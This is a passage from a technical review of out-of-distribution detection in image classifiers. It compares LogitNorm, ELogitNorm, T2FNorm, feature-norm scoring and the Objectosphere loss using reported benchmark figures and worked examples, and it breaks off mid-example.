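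The gap was much narrower on CIFAR-100. In a ResNet-18 trained with LogitNorm, Regmi and colleagues measured logit norms of 1.03 on familiar images and 0.66 on house numbers. The ratio between them was 1.56, compared with 1.26 under cross-entropy. The corresponding feature norms were 1.63 and 1.21. LogitNorm does not act on the feature vector directly, but it reduced the feature norm on familiar images by a factor of about seven and raised the ratio between the two feature norms from 1.15 to 1.35.

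Regmi and colleagues also repeated the detection test as a comparison for their own method, using nine OOD sets and three kinds of network. Mean FPR95 with the softmax confidence fell from 51.9% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.4% to 67.6% on CIFAR-100. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is substantial, but about half the size that Wei and colleagues reported.

### Near-OOD images

None of Wei and colleagues' six sets is near-OOD. Four of them show scenes, and the other two contain textures and house numbers. Two later papers tested LogitNorm on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, both with a ResNet-18. One is Abrahao's *GEODE*. The other is by Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*. Near-OOD AUROC with the softmax confidence was:

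| Training data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm, Abrahao | LogitNorm, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 89.74% | 92.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 78.60% | 78.47% |

In both papers, LogitNorm makes near-OOD detection worse on CIFAR-100 and better on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 gain is 1.7 points in one and 4.3 in the other. Ding and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and Abrahao lists 200, so training length may partly explain the difference, as may the choice of τ.

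Differences in networks and training code are unlikely to be the whole reason these results look so much weaker than the original ones. Ding and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-100 networks on far-OOD images, with the same loss and score, and there LogitNorm raised AUROC from 77.76% to 81.53%, whereas on near-OOD images it lowered AUROC by 1.8 points. The drop in FPR95 from 49.52% to 15.65% is therefore evidence that LogitNorm helps reject digits, textures and scenes, but it is a poor guide to whether a classifier trained on 100 kinds of object will reject a new kind. An image of a new object probably activates many of the same features as the training objects, which would make its logit vector nearly as long as theirs.

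In Abrahao's CIFAR-100 experiments, extending training to 400 epochs left LogitNorm's near-OOD AUROC practically unchanged at 78.59%, while ordinary training rose to 81.69%. LogitNorm's energy score rose slightly, from 74.02% to 74.49%, and its KNN score rose from 76.75% to 77.76%, so it fell further behind because ordinary training improved more. These figures don't support Abrahao's statement that LogitNorm "degrades with longer training", which Abrahao attributes to interference with neural collapse. The evidence for that explanation is also indirect, since it consists of these detection scores rather than a measurement of how far the LogitNorm features had collapsed.

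### The energy score and its temperature

The papers disagree most sharply about the energy score. Wei and colleagues report that LogitNorm improves it, with average FPR95 falling from 26.82% to 19.14% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.87% to 65.46% on CIFAR-100. Regmi and colleagues found that it could become far worse on CIFAR-10, although other scores improved on the same networks. Their FPR95 figures, again for cross-entropy and then LogitNorm, were:

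| Network | Energy score | ODIN | Softmax with a fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 30.3% → 73.9% | 34.7% → 21.7% | 39.3% → 23.2% |
| WRN-40-2 | 35.4% → 54.9% | 43.0% → 20.2% | 45.1% → 22.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.7% → 37.0% | 38.7% → 19.4% | 45.6% → 22.5% |

ODIN is a version of the softmax confidence that uses a temperature of 1,000 and slightly alters the image before scoring it.

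The likely cause is the temperature T in the energy score. When the logits are small compared with T, expanding the exponentials gives

T log Σ_j exp(z_j / T) ≈ T log k + z̄ + v / (2T)

where z̄ is the mean of the image's k logits and v is their variance. At T = 1 the first term is log k, which is the same for every image. If the logits average zero, v equals ‖z‖²/k, so at Wei and colleagues' average norms the last term is about 0.11 for familiar images and 0.01 for house numbers. The score is then nearly log k plus the mean logit.

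The mean logit is a bad measure of familiarity. In the best direction for LogitNorm the logits average exactly zero, so training pushes the mean towards zero for familiar images. Nothing controls it for unfamiliar ones. Three invented images for a ten-class network, with Wei and colleagues' average norms, show how much damage this can do:

| Image | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy, T = 1 | Energy, T = 0.1 |
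|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, norm 1.48 | one of 1.40, nine of −0.16 | 0.35 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Unfamiliar, norm 0.49 | one of 0.46, nine of −0.05 | 0.16 | 2.32 | 0.47 |
| Unfamiliar, norm 0.49 | ten of 0.155 | 0.10 | 2.46 | 0.39 |

The third image has flat logits, so its softmax confidence is as low as possible. At T = 1 its energy score almost matches the familiar image's, and would exceed it with a norm of 0.52. At T = 0.1 the familiar image has a much higher energy score than the other two.

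Wei and colleagues used a temperature of T = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and T = 0.01 on CIFAR-100 for their LogitNorm networks. Dividing by 0.1 raises an average logit norm of 1.48 to 14.8, close to the 12.80 of their ordinary network, and the energy score then works much as it does after ordinary training. Abrahao defines the score without a temperature, so T = 1. Regmi and colleagues call their energy score "parameter-free" and mention no temperature, so they almost certainly used T = 1 too.

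ODIN's results fit this explanation. It divides the logits by a temperature of 1,000, which makes them even smaller, yet it detected unfamiliar images well on the same DenseNet on which the energy score failed. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax, so ODIN in effect ranks images by how far the largest logit exceeds the mean logit. Small logits therefore do no harm by themselves, and the energy score failed here because it adds the mean logit.

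A direct test would be to compute the energy score at both temperatures on the same network, but neither Wei and colleagues nor Regmi and colleagues report doing so. T = 1 isn't always harmful. In Abrahao's runs, LogitNorm raised the near-OOD AUROC of the energy score from 87.58% to 91.04% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 79.38% to 74.02% on CIFAR-100 and to below chance on ImageNet-200. One would expect such erratic results if the score depended on where the mean logits of unfamiliar images happened to fall.

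In practice there is little reason to use the energy score with LogitNorm. Even at the temperatures Wei and colleagues chose, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 19.14%, compared with 15.65% for plain softmax confidence, and on CIFAR-100 it was about seven points worse.

### Two kinds of collapse

Ding and colleagues conclude that LogitNorm compresses the features into too few directions and pulls them too close to the origin. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm, the feature vectors varied mostly along a few independent directions, with close to zero variation along many others. They also trained a network with only two features, so that they could plot every image as a point without distorting distances. Images of house numbers clustered around the origin, and the CIFAR-10 images lay further out.

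The loss of directions is a plausible problem for any score that compares features. Abrahao's KNN results are consistent with this, since LogitNorm lowered near-OOD AUROC by about one point on both CIFAR datasets. The clustering at the origin is less clearly a fault, because the softmax confidence relies on unfamiliar images having short features. Ding and colleagues note that networks tend to produce short features for these images anyway.

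They also blame feature collapse for LogitNorm's poor results with ReAct, a method that clips unusually large features before scoring. ReAct normally computes an energy score from the clipped features, so the temperature could explain at least part of those poor results.

### Scaling by the distance to decision boundaries

Ding and colleagues' remedy, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by a different quantity. A decision boundary between two classes is the set of feature vectors for which their logits are equal. If m is the predicted class, the distance from h to its boundary with class i is (z_m − z_i) / ‖w_m − w_i‖, where w_m and w_i are rows of W. ELogitNorm takes the average of these distances over the other k − 1 classes:

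D(h) = (1 / (k − 1)) Σ_{i≠m} |(w_m − w_i)·h + b_m − b_i| / ‖w_m − w_i‖

The loss is cross-entropy on the logits divided by D(h):

L = −log( exp(z_y / D(h)) / Σ_j exp(z_j / D(h)) )

For example, take a network with two features, three classes and no bias, whose rows of W are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). An image with h = (2, 1) has logits of 6, 4 and 0. The boundary with the second class is 2/5 = 0.4 away and the boundary with the third is 6/3 = 2 away, so D is 1.2 and the scaled logits are 5, 3.33 and 0. Doubling h doubles both the logits and D, so the scaled logits stay the same and, as in LogitNorm, lengthening the features does not reduce the training loss.

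Doubling W instead doubles the logits but leaves the boundaries where they are, so D is still 1.2 and the scaled logits become 10, 6.67 and 0. The size of the weights therefore controls how sharp the training probabilities are, as τ does in LogitNorm. This is why ELogitNorm doesn't need τ or a search for its value. Ding and colleagues estimate ELogitNorm's extra computation at 9–10% of the arithmetic for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K, and much less with fewer classes.

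Ding and colleagues' theoretical argument for ELogitNorm is weaker than the method's results. They claim that logit norm and feature norm are nearly proportional, so they treat LogitNorm as dividing by ‖h‖, which is zero only at the origin. ELogitNorm instead divides by D(h), which is zero wherever all the logits are equal. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this is a 503-dimensional space. They argue that features therefore have much more room under ELogitNorm and need not collapse to a point.

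But LogitNorm divides by the norm of the logits, which are all zero wherever Wh = −b. That is ten equations in 512 unknowns, so the solutions normally fill 502 dimensions. Counted the same way, the solutions for ELogitNorm fill one more dimension. The proportionality also holds only for the part of h that W uses. The argument also does not show that training drives the divisor towards zero, since shrinking the features leaves the loss unchanged in both methods, apart from the effect of the bias. The measured spread of the features is better evidence, and it was more even after ELogitNorm than after LogitNorm.

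### ELogitNorm's results

Ding and colleagues followed the OpenOOD procedure with three seeds. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the three smaller datasets and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs on ImageNet-1K. AUROC with the softmax confidence was:

| Training data | OOD group | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 92.33% | 92.89% |
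| | Far | 90.73% | 96.74% | 96.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 78.47% | 79.68% |
| | Far | 77.76% | 81.53% | 84.51% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 82.66% | 83.06% |
| | Far | 90.13% | 93.04% | 93.58% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02% | 74.62% | 76.88% |
| | Far | 85.23% | 91.54% | 93.19% |

ELogitNorm beats LogitNorm in seven of the eight rows and practically ties in the other. The differences are about half a point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, and between one and three points elsewhere. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy training, ELogitNorm is much better on far-OOD images for every dataset, but still slightly worse on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

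The near-OOD averages also hide a split. On every dataset except CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm improved on cross-entropy for the easier near-OOD set and did worse on the harder one:

| Training data | Easier near-OOD set | Harder near-OOD set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet: 82.07% → 83.37% | CIFAR-10: 78.47% → 76.00% |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO: 86.29% → 87.12% | SSB-hard: 80.38% → 79.00% |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO: 79.95% → 83.24% | SSB-hard: 72.09% → 70.52% |

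The overall near-OOD gain on ImageNet-1K comes entirely from NINCO. Ding and colleagues suggest that the classifier's low accuracy explains the worse results on CIFAR-100, because distance to a misplaced boundary is unreliable. This may be part of the reason, but ImageNet-200 shows the same split with a much more accurate classifier.

The KNN score scales every feature vector to length 1, so it can be used to check whether ELogitNorm improves more than the norms. Its near-OOD AUROC rose from 90.64% to 92.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.57% to 82.73% on ImageNet-200, and its far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 rose from 93.16% to 96.08%. The directions of the features must therefore have become more informative too, although KNN's results hardly changed on CIFAR-100.

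Ding and colleagues present ELogitNorm as a way to improve many scores at once, and it does so on CIFAR-10. The largest near-OOD gain there is for SCALE, which rescales the features before scoring and whose AUROC rose from 82.62% to 92.36%. In the supplement's tables for larger label sets, near-OOD AUROC fell for all six scores tested on CIFAR-100 and for four of the six on ImageNet-200, where SCALE dropped from 84.84% to 80.84%. These results contradict Ding and colleagues' statement in the supplement that all six scores improve consistently on both near- and far-OOD images for these label sets. Ordinary training with SCALE remained the best near-OOD combination they tested on ImageNet-200.

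## Normalising features in training and dropping the step at test time

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm rescale the logits, while T2FNorm, proposed by Regmi and colleagues, rescales the feature vector one layer earlier. It does so during training and when the network classifies an image, but the detector uses the feature vector at its original length to score how familiar the image is. Haas and colleagues posted almost the same method a month later, in June 2023, and describe the two as concurrent.

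The normalising step comes from face recognition. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa, in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017), found that a face network produced longer feature vectors for good photographs than for poor ones. They gave every vector the same length so that the network would handle the poor ones better, and they kept the constraint at test time. Haas, Yolland and Rabus also normalised at test time in an earlier paper on unfamiliar inputs, *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). The newer methods drop the step at test time so that the length can be measured.

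### The algorithm

Let h be the raw feature vector and τ a constant, which Regmi and colleagues set to 0.1. T2FNorm then works as follows:

1. In training, replace h with h / (τ‖h‖), which always has length 1/τ = 10. Pass it through the last layer and apply cross-entropy.
2. To score an image, pass h / τ through the last layer, without dividing by the norm. Compute the softmax confidence or another score from the logits, and reject the image if the score is below the threshold.
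3. To classify an accepted image, use h / (τ‖h‖) again and pick the class with the largest logit.

Haas and colleagues omit τ, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1, and use ‖h‖ as their familiarity score. Their version adds two lines of code to an ordinary program, one to save the norm and one to normalise the vector.

As an example, take a network with two features and two classes, whose rows of W are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with no bias. The two images below have invented features that point in the same direction, with the average lengths that Regmi and colleagues measured on familiar and unfamiliar images:

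| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Features h | (0.72, 0.54) | (0.12, 0.09) |
| Norm (Haas and colleagues' score) | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Logits for classifying | 8, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Top probability for classifying | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Logits for scoring | 7.2, 5.4 | 1.2, 0.9 |
| Softmax confidence for scoring | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The network gives the two images the same score with normalisation, but gives the unfamiliar image a much lower score without it. Because classification uses the normalised vector, the length of h can't change the predicted class, even in a network with a bias.

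Weight decay can shrink the last layer of a LogitNorm network without raising the loss. Under T2FNorm, however, the training logits are Wu/τ + b, where u = h/‖h‖, so larger weights still sharpen the probabilities and lower the loss. Regmi and colleagues report that the average positive last-layer weight on CIFAR-10 was 0.283 with T2FNorm, 0.107 with ordinary training and 0.032 with LogitNorm. They argue that larger, more distinct weights tie each class to a few features that unfamiliar images lack.

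### Why each step lengthens the vector

Multiplying h by any positive number c leaves h/‖h‖ unchanged, so the loss is unchanged too:

L(ch) = L(h)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives

h · ∇L(h) = 0

A dot product of zero means that the gradient is perpendicular to h. Written out in the same notation as for LogitNorm, the gradient is

∇L(h) = (I − uuᵀ) Wᵀ(p − e_y) / (τ‖h‖)

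A gradient step of size η moves the vector to h′ = h − η∇L(h). Since the two parts are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + η²‖∇L(h)‖²

The last term is never negative, so the vector can't get shorter, and it gets longer whenever the gradient isn't zero. For example, h = (3, 4) has length 5. A perpendicular step of (−0.4, 0.3) takes it to (2.6, 4.3), which has length 5.02.

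The gradient also contains 1/‖h‖, so short vectors move further than long ones. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) warns that the gradient could become dangerously large for a very short vector. Growth slows as vectors get longer. If the rest of the gradient stayed the same size, the length would grow roughly as the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling it would take sixteen times as many steps.

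Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, prove that feature vectors lengthen in the same way in networks that learn without labels. Such a network learns to map two altered copies of an image to feature vectors that point in the same direction, and the loss ignores the vectors' lengths. If both vectors have length ρ and the angle between them is φ, one gradient step with learning rate η raises their cosine by less than 2η sin²φ / ρ². Doubling the lengths cuts this limit to a quarter, so long vectors also align more slowly.

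All of these results assume that training adjusts h directly. In a real network, a training step changes the weights, and the same weights produce every image's vector, so a step that would lengthen one vector can shorten another. Draganov and colleagues saw vectors shrink in one type of network even without weight decay, and attribute this to the shared weights.

### Why familiar images end up longer

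Ordinary cross-entropy favours feature vectors of equal length, which Haas and colleagues blame for the weak signal in ordinary networks. Normalisation makes the vectors equal in length before they enter the loss, so the raw lengths are free to vary, while the loss still controls the directions. In *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2022) fix the lengths of both the features and the rows of W, and treat the features as free variables instead of the output of a network. They prove that every local minimum of the loss is then a complete neural collapse.

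They also give an extreme example, in which they optimised features for 100 classes in only two dimensions. With free feature lengths, ordinary cross-entropy gave an average loss of 1.63 and an accuracy of 49.9%. Normalising the features raised the loss to 3.84 but also raised the accuracy to 100%. This fits Zhang and Xiang's view that free lengths let a network lower its loss on easy images while neglecting hard ones.

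Haas and colleagues argue that the lengths grow more for familiar images because some patterns occur in many training images, so training updates the weights for those patterns in batch after batch. An image that contains them gets a long vector. Images with rare or noisy patterns benefit from fewer updates, and an image from an unknown class may contain hardly any of the common patterns. They also suggest that vectors that have moved further are closer to where the classifier needs them, because training has done more to position them.

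To check this, they took a network trained for 60 epochs and grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by their final feature norm: below 10, from 10 to 20, from 20 to 30, and above 40. They then ran the images through the network saved after each epoch and, for each group, added up the mean squared change in the features from one epoch to the next. The groups with the largest final norms had changed the most. In ordinary networks, this pattern was slightly reversed over 60 epochs, and over 350 epochs all groups changed by about the same amount.

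The result is what the account predicts, but the cause could also run the other way, since turning a vector through a given angle moves its tip farther if the vector is longer. A 10-degree turn moves the tip by 7.0 for a vector of length 40, but by only 0.9 for one of length 5. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same effect should have produced some of the pattern in the ordinary network, where the norms ranged from under 5 to over 9.

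Draganov and colleagues come closer to a causal test, because they varied how often each class appeared. They trained a small two-layer network on artificial data in four classes. The first class made up about half of the examples, the second about a quarter, and so on. The loss used the labels but ignored the lengths of the feature vectors. Over training, the vectors of the frequent classes became longer than those of the rare ones. Without the imbalance, vectors in crowded regions of feature space were longer than those in sparse regions.

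They found a similar ordering in real images. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 without labels for 512 epochs, the norms were slightly lower on CIFAR-10 test images than on the training images, and substantially lower on CIFAR-100 images. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the lower norms.

These experiments make the familiarity account more plausible but do not fully establish it. An unfamiliar image is not used in training, so the length of its feature vector depends entirely on how far it shares patterns with the training images. Haas and colleagues leave a causal analysis of the mechanism to future work, and Draganov and colleagues leave open how the norm depends on an input's dissimilarity from the training data.

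### Norms near 1 and norms in the tens

The average feature norm on CIFAR-10 was 0.90 in Regmi and colleagues' ResNet-18, whereas many training images in Haas and colleagues' ResNet-18 had norms between 10 and 30, and some were above 40. Regmi and colleagues also report that the norm fell substantially during training with T2FNorm but rose in their ordinary network. The fall seems at first to contradict the proof that each step lengthens the vector.

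Weight decay is the likely reason. The loss doesn't change when all the feature vectors shrink together, so weight decay can shorten them at no cost. Draganov and colleagues saw both outcomes in one of their unlabelled set-ups. Without weight decay the norms kept growing, and with a suitable amount they declined gradually. The training details of the two papers are:

| | T2FNorm | Haas and colleagues |
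|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | Not stated |
| Epochs (ResNet-18) | 100 | 60 (350 in a longer run) |
| Starting learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Batch size | Not stated | 1,024 where memory allowed |
| τ | 0.1 | None |
| Other changes to the network | None stated | Leaky ReLU, spectral normalisation |

Leaky ReLU passes a small fraction of each negative value, and spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input. Haas and colleagues mention that larger weight decay values gave worse results, which suggests their usual value was low or zero.

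Even the same weight decay would have had much less effect in Haas and colleagues' runs than in Regmi and colleagues', because Haas and colleagues took far fewer steps. Their 60 epochs with batches of 1,024 come to about 2,900 steps. Regmi and colleagues' 100 epochs would come to about 39,000 with batches of 128, a common choice for CIFAR-10. At each step, weight decay multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. At λ = 0.0005, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by about 10% over Haas and colleagues' schedule. Over Regmi and colleagues', it would shrink the weight by about 60% if their learning rate averaged half its starting value.

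The changes to the network are a less likely cause, because the norms were similar under ordinary training. Regmi and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 had an average norm of 6.16, and Haas and colleagues grouped the norms of theirs at 5, 7 and 9. The norms differ greatly only when the loss doesn't depend on feature length, so that weight decay and the number of training steps determine the length instead. Neither paper reports norms at different weight decay settings, so this explanation is still an inference.

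Regmi and colleagues instead take the norm of 0.90 as evidence that familiar images lie close to the unit sphere even before normalisation, while unfamiliar ones lie well inside it. But the loss is the same whether a vector has length 0.9 or 30, so it doesn't push the raw vectors towards length 1. Regmi and colleagues also found 0.90 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the figure is stable for their training settings, but Haas and colleagues' results show that other settings can give different norms.

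The overall length of the features matters if the score is the softmax confidence. At norms near 1, the scoring logits are about as large as the training logits, so the confidence can vary. If the two images in the earlier example had norms of 30 and 5, their confidences would be 1.0 and 0.99995. Haas and colleagues had this problem and could fix it only by scaling the features down by an amount they tuned on the test data. They recommend using the norm directly, which needs no such adjustment. T2FNorm's softmax score may therefore depend on weight decay, unlike a score based on the norm itself.

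### T2FNorm's results

Regmi and colleagues tested the method on nine OOD sets, with five training runs for each combination of network, dataset and loss. Average FPR95 with the softmax confidence was:

| Network | Training data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 78.9% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| WRN-40-2 | CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 22.6% | 22.4% |
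| | CIFAR-100 | 81.8% | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 24.0% | 21.0% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 66.8% | 64.1% |

T2FNorm is far better than ordinary training in every row. Its lead over LogitNorm is much smaller, from almost nothing on WRN-40-2 to 4.4 points on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100. On ResNet-18, the AUROCs for ordinary training, LogitNorm and T2FNorm were 90.7%, 96.0% and 96.5% on CIFAR-10, and 79.0%, 80.1% and 83.2% on CIFAR-100.

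With the energy score, average FPR95 over the three CIFAR-10 networks was 20.1% for T2FNorm, 34.5% for cross-entropy and 55.3% for LogitNorm. Much of T2FNorm's large lead probably comes from temperature. On CIFAR-100, Regmi and colleagues report an average logit norm of 1.31 on familiar images. This must be the norm before division by τ, because logits that short couldn't separate 100 classes with any confidence. Dividing by τ = 0.1 raises the norm to about 13, similar to that of an ordinary network. T2FNorm thus includes the rescaling that Wei and colleagues applied separately when they used the energy score with LogitNorm.

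Scores that still work when logits are small give a fairer comparison. With ODIN, the average FPR95 over three networks was 20.4% for LogitNorm and 18.7% for T2FNorm on CIFAR-10, and 63.4% and 61.4% on CIFAR-100. With a fitted temperature, the averages were 22.7% and 20.9% on CIFAR-10, and 61.0% and 58.7% on CIFAR-100. T2FNorm's real advantage over LogitNorm therefore seems to be about two percentage points.

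The feature norms suggest a bigger improvement than that. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images:

| Training | ID norm | OOD norm | Separability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

T2FNorm more than doubles LogitNorm's ratio but lowers average FPR95 on this network only from 22.1% to 19.7%. Once most house-number images are well below the threshold, shortening their feature vectors further hardly affects FPR95, and a high ratio on house numbers is weak evidence about images that resemble the training classes. Regmi and colleagues also tried fixing the L1 norm instead of the Euclidean norm, which raised the ratio to 8.5 but worsened FPR95 to 24.0%. On CIFAR-100, the T2FNorm norms were 0.90 and 0.32, a ratio of 2.9.

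### Leaving the normalisation on

One ablation normalises the features at scoring time as well. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this raised average FPR95 from 19.7% to 48.7%. By OOD set, the results were:

| OOD set | FPR95, normalised when scoring | FPR95, T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.8% | 45.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.6% | 34.4% |
| Places365 | 56.5% | 32.8% |
| Textures | 48.4% | 24.8% |
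| iSUN | 48.2% | 13.9% |
| LSUN, resized | 45.6% | 13.3% |
| SVHN | 50.4% | 9.0% |
| MNIST | 44.1% | 3.1% |
| LSUN, cropped | 27.3% | 0.9% |

The ablation measures how much of T2FNorm's improvement comes from the directions of the features and how much from their lengths. Ordinary training gives an average FPR95 of 53.4%. Training with normalised features and scoring by direction alone lowers this by about 5 points, and using the raw lengths as well lowers it by a further 29. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the lengths.

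The benefit is smallest on CIFAR-100, the set that most resembles the training data. T2FNorm accepts 45.3% of those images as familiar, compared with 0.9% of the cropped LSUN scenes. It accepts an average of about 40% on the two near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and 14% on the other seven. The headline average of 19.7% therefore depends heavily on seven of the nine sets being easier.

Near-OOD detection still improved. The AUROCs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were 91.6% and 94.2%, which average 92.9%. That is practically the same as ELogitNorm's 92.89% on OpenOOD's near sets, although the two papers may not have used the same test images.

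T2FNorm normalises the output of the last of a ResNet-18's four main blocks. Normalising an earlier block instead detects unfamiliar inputs much less well than ordinary training does. When Regmi and colleagues moved the step to the first, second or third block, FPR95 was 96.6%, 95.1% and 80.7% respectively, compared with 53.4% for ordinary training. They attribute this to early blocks detecting simple patterns such as edges, while later ones detect parts of objects.

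Another likely reason is that dropping the normalisation has a simple effect only when it was applied right before the last layer. That layer is linear, so a shorter input shortens Wh by the same factor. The output of an earlier block passes through several non-linear layers, which were trained with that output at a fixed length. At scoring time its length varies, and there's no reason to expect the result to still reflect familiarity.

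The choice of τ matters less than it does for LogitNorm. Regmi and colleagues found good results for τ between 0.05 and 1. The best value was 0.1, which they used for all three networks and both datasets. Detection and accuracy both became much worse for τ above 1, or at 0.01 and below. The wide usable range makes sense because the training logits are Wu/τ + b, and multiplying τ and W by the same number leaves them unchanged. The network can therefore make up for a poor τ by learning larger or smaller weights. Weight decay and the limited length of training restrict this, which would explain why extreme values fail.

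### Haas and colleagues' results

Haas and colleagues used the feature norm as the only score. AUROC for ordinary training, and then with normalisation, was:

| Training data | Network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 82.4% → 95.8% | 84.4% → 88.4% | 86.4% → 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 77.8% → 97.4% | 81.0% → 88.7% | 80.5% → 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 85.8% → 98.6% | 77.7% → 90.4% | 77.8% → 91.9% |
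| German traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 50.5% → 95.6% | 45.7% → 93.6% | 49.4% → 94.8% |

The traffic-sign network, whose norm was no better than chance after ordinary training, shows the largest change.

The two CIFAR-10 ResNets with normalisation were trained for 60 and 100 epochs, whereas the ordinary ones were trained for 350. Training the normalised networks for 350 epochs didn't help consistently. On the ResNet-18, AUROC rose to 89.7% on CIFAR-100 but fell to 96.0% on SVHN. On the ResNet-50, it fell on all three sets. The normalised networks still did much better than the ordinary ones in every case, so the difference in training length doesn't explain their advantage.

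Over 15 runs of the 60-epoch ResNet-18, AUROC on SVHN ranged from 96.3% to 98.6%, but FPR95 ranged from 6.9% to 23.5%. An FPR95 figure from a single run of this method could therefore be misleading.

Haas and colleagues say that their method isn't state of the art and present it as a simple baseline that needs little compute. When they retrained LogitNorm with the same changes to the network, it scored 97.1% on SVHN and 91.0% on CIFAR-100. This was slightly behind their method on SVHN but more than two points ahead on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set. SSD+, which takes more compute to train, reached 99.9% and 93.4% on a ResNet-50.

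T2FNorm also had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100 than Haas and colleagues' ResNet-18, 91.6% compared with 88.7%. The choice of score can hardly explain the gap, because Haas and colleagues got 88.7% again when they scaled down their features and used the softmax confidence, and 88.9% with the norm of the logits. The differences in training seem a more likely cause.

Other measurements support their view that normalised training puts more information into the norm. With normalised training, the average norm was much larger for CIFAR-10 images than for house numbers, scrambled images or pure noise, whereas in the ordinary network the four averages were nearly equal. Accuracy rose almost steadily with the norm, so a short feature vector can also be a sign that the network may have misclassified a familiar image.

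### Normalised features with a distance score

*Don't Collapse Your Features* normalises features only after training, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. Its method, GOEN, takes feature vectors from an early and a late stage of the network and scales them to length 1. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar features vary little. A small extra network combines this distance with two other measures into a final score. This extra network learns from 5,000 images of house numbers, which serve as real outliers, and from random noise.

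The paper bases its main finding, that center loss makes this detector worse, on a drop in average AUROC from 94.83% without center loss to 93.66% with it. The proposed explanation is that very tight clusters distort the estimate of how features vary, which is used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

The evidence for this is thin, because the comparison uses one training run of each variant. Over five runs with center loss, average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If runs without center loss vary as much, two runs of the same method would often differ by the 1.17 points that separate the two variants. In another ablation, the paper says that leaving out the house numbers when training the extra network reduces average AUROC, but its table shows a slight rise, from 93.66% to 93.77%.

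Zhang and Xiang's results suggest that the effect of center loss depends on the score and the last layer. Center loss weakened the cosine score in their ordinary network but greatly improved the norm score in the network with a cosine-only last layer. That layer ignores feature length in training, as T2FNorm does, so center loss might help T2FNorm even if it harms a distance score. Neither study tested center loss with T2FNorm.

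GOEN also provides no evidence for or against normalising the features, because none of its ablations removes that step. Its distance measure discards the feature norm, the source of most of T2FNorm's improvement. Some information about the norm still reaches the final score, because one of the two other measures is the entropy of the class probabilities, which the network computes from the raw features.

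## Teaching small norms with real outliers

The normalising methods train only on familiar images. A more direct approach is to add unfamiliar images, or outliers, to the training set and penalise the norm of their features. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) introduced this idea in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* and called their version the Objectosphere loss.

### The Objectosphere loss

Dhamija and colleagues noticed that a digit classifier usually produced shorter feature vectors for characters from an unknown script than for digits, and they designed a loss to widen the gap. They started with what they call the Entropic Open-Set loss. For k classes, it is

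J_E = −log p_y for a familiar image of class y

J_E = −(1/k) Σ_c log p_c for an outlier

For familiar images this is ordinary cross-entropy. For an outlier it is lowest, at log k, when every class gets the same probability. The Objectosphere loss adds a term for the feature norm:

J_R = J_E + λ · max(ξ − ‖h‖, 0)² for a familiar image

J_R = J_E + λ · ‖h‖² for an outlier

Here ξ is the minimum norm for familiar images and λ sets the weight of the new term. The term penalises familiar images with norms below ξ and outliers with norms above zero.

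As an example, take a network with two features and two classes, whose rows of W are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with no bias. Let ξ = 5 and λ = 0.1:

| | Familiar image, class 1 | Outlier A | Outlier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features h | (3, 0) | (2, 1.5) | (3, 3) |
| Norm | 3 | 2.5 | 4.24 |
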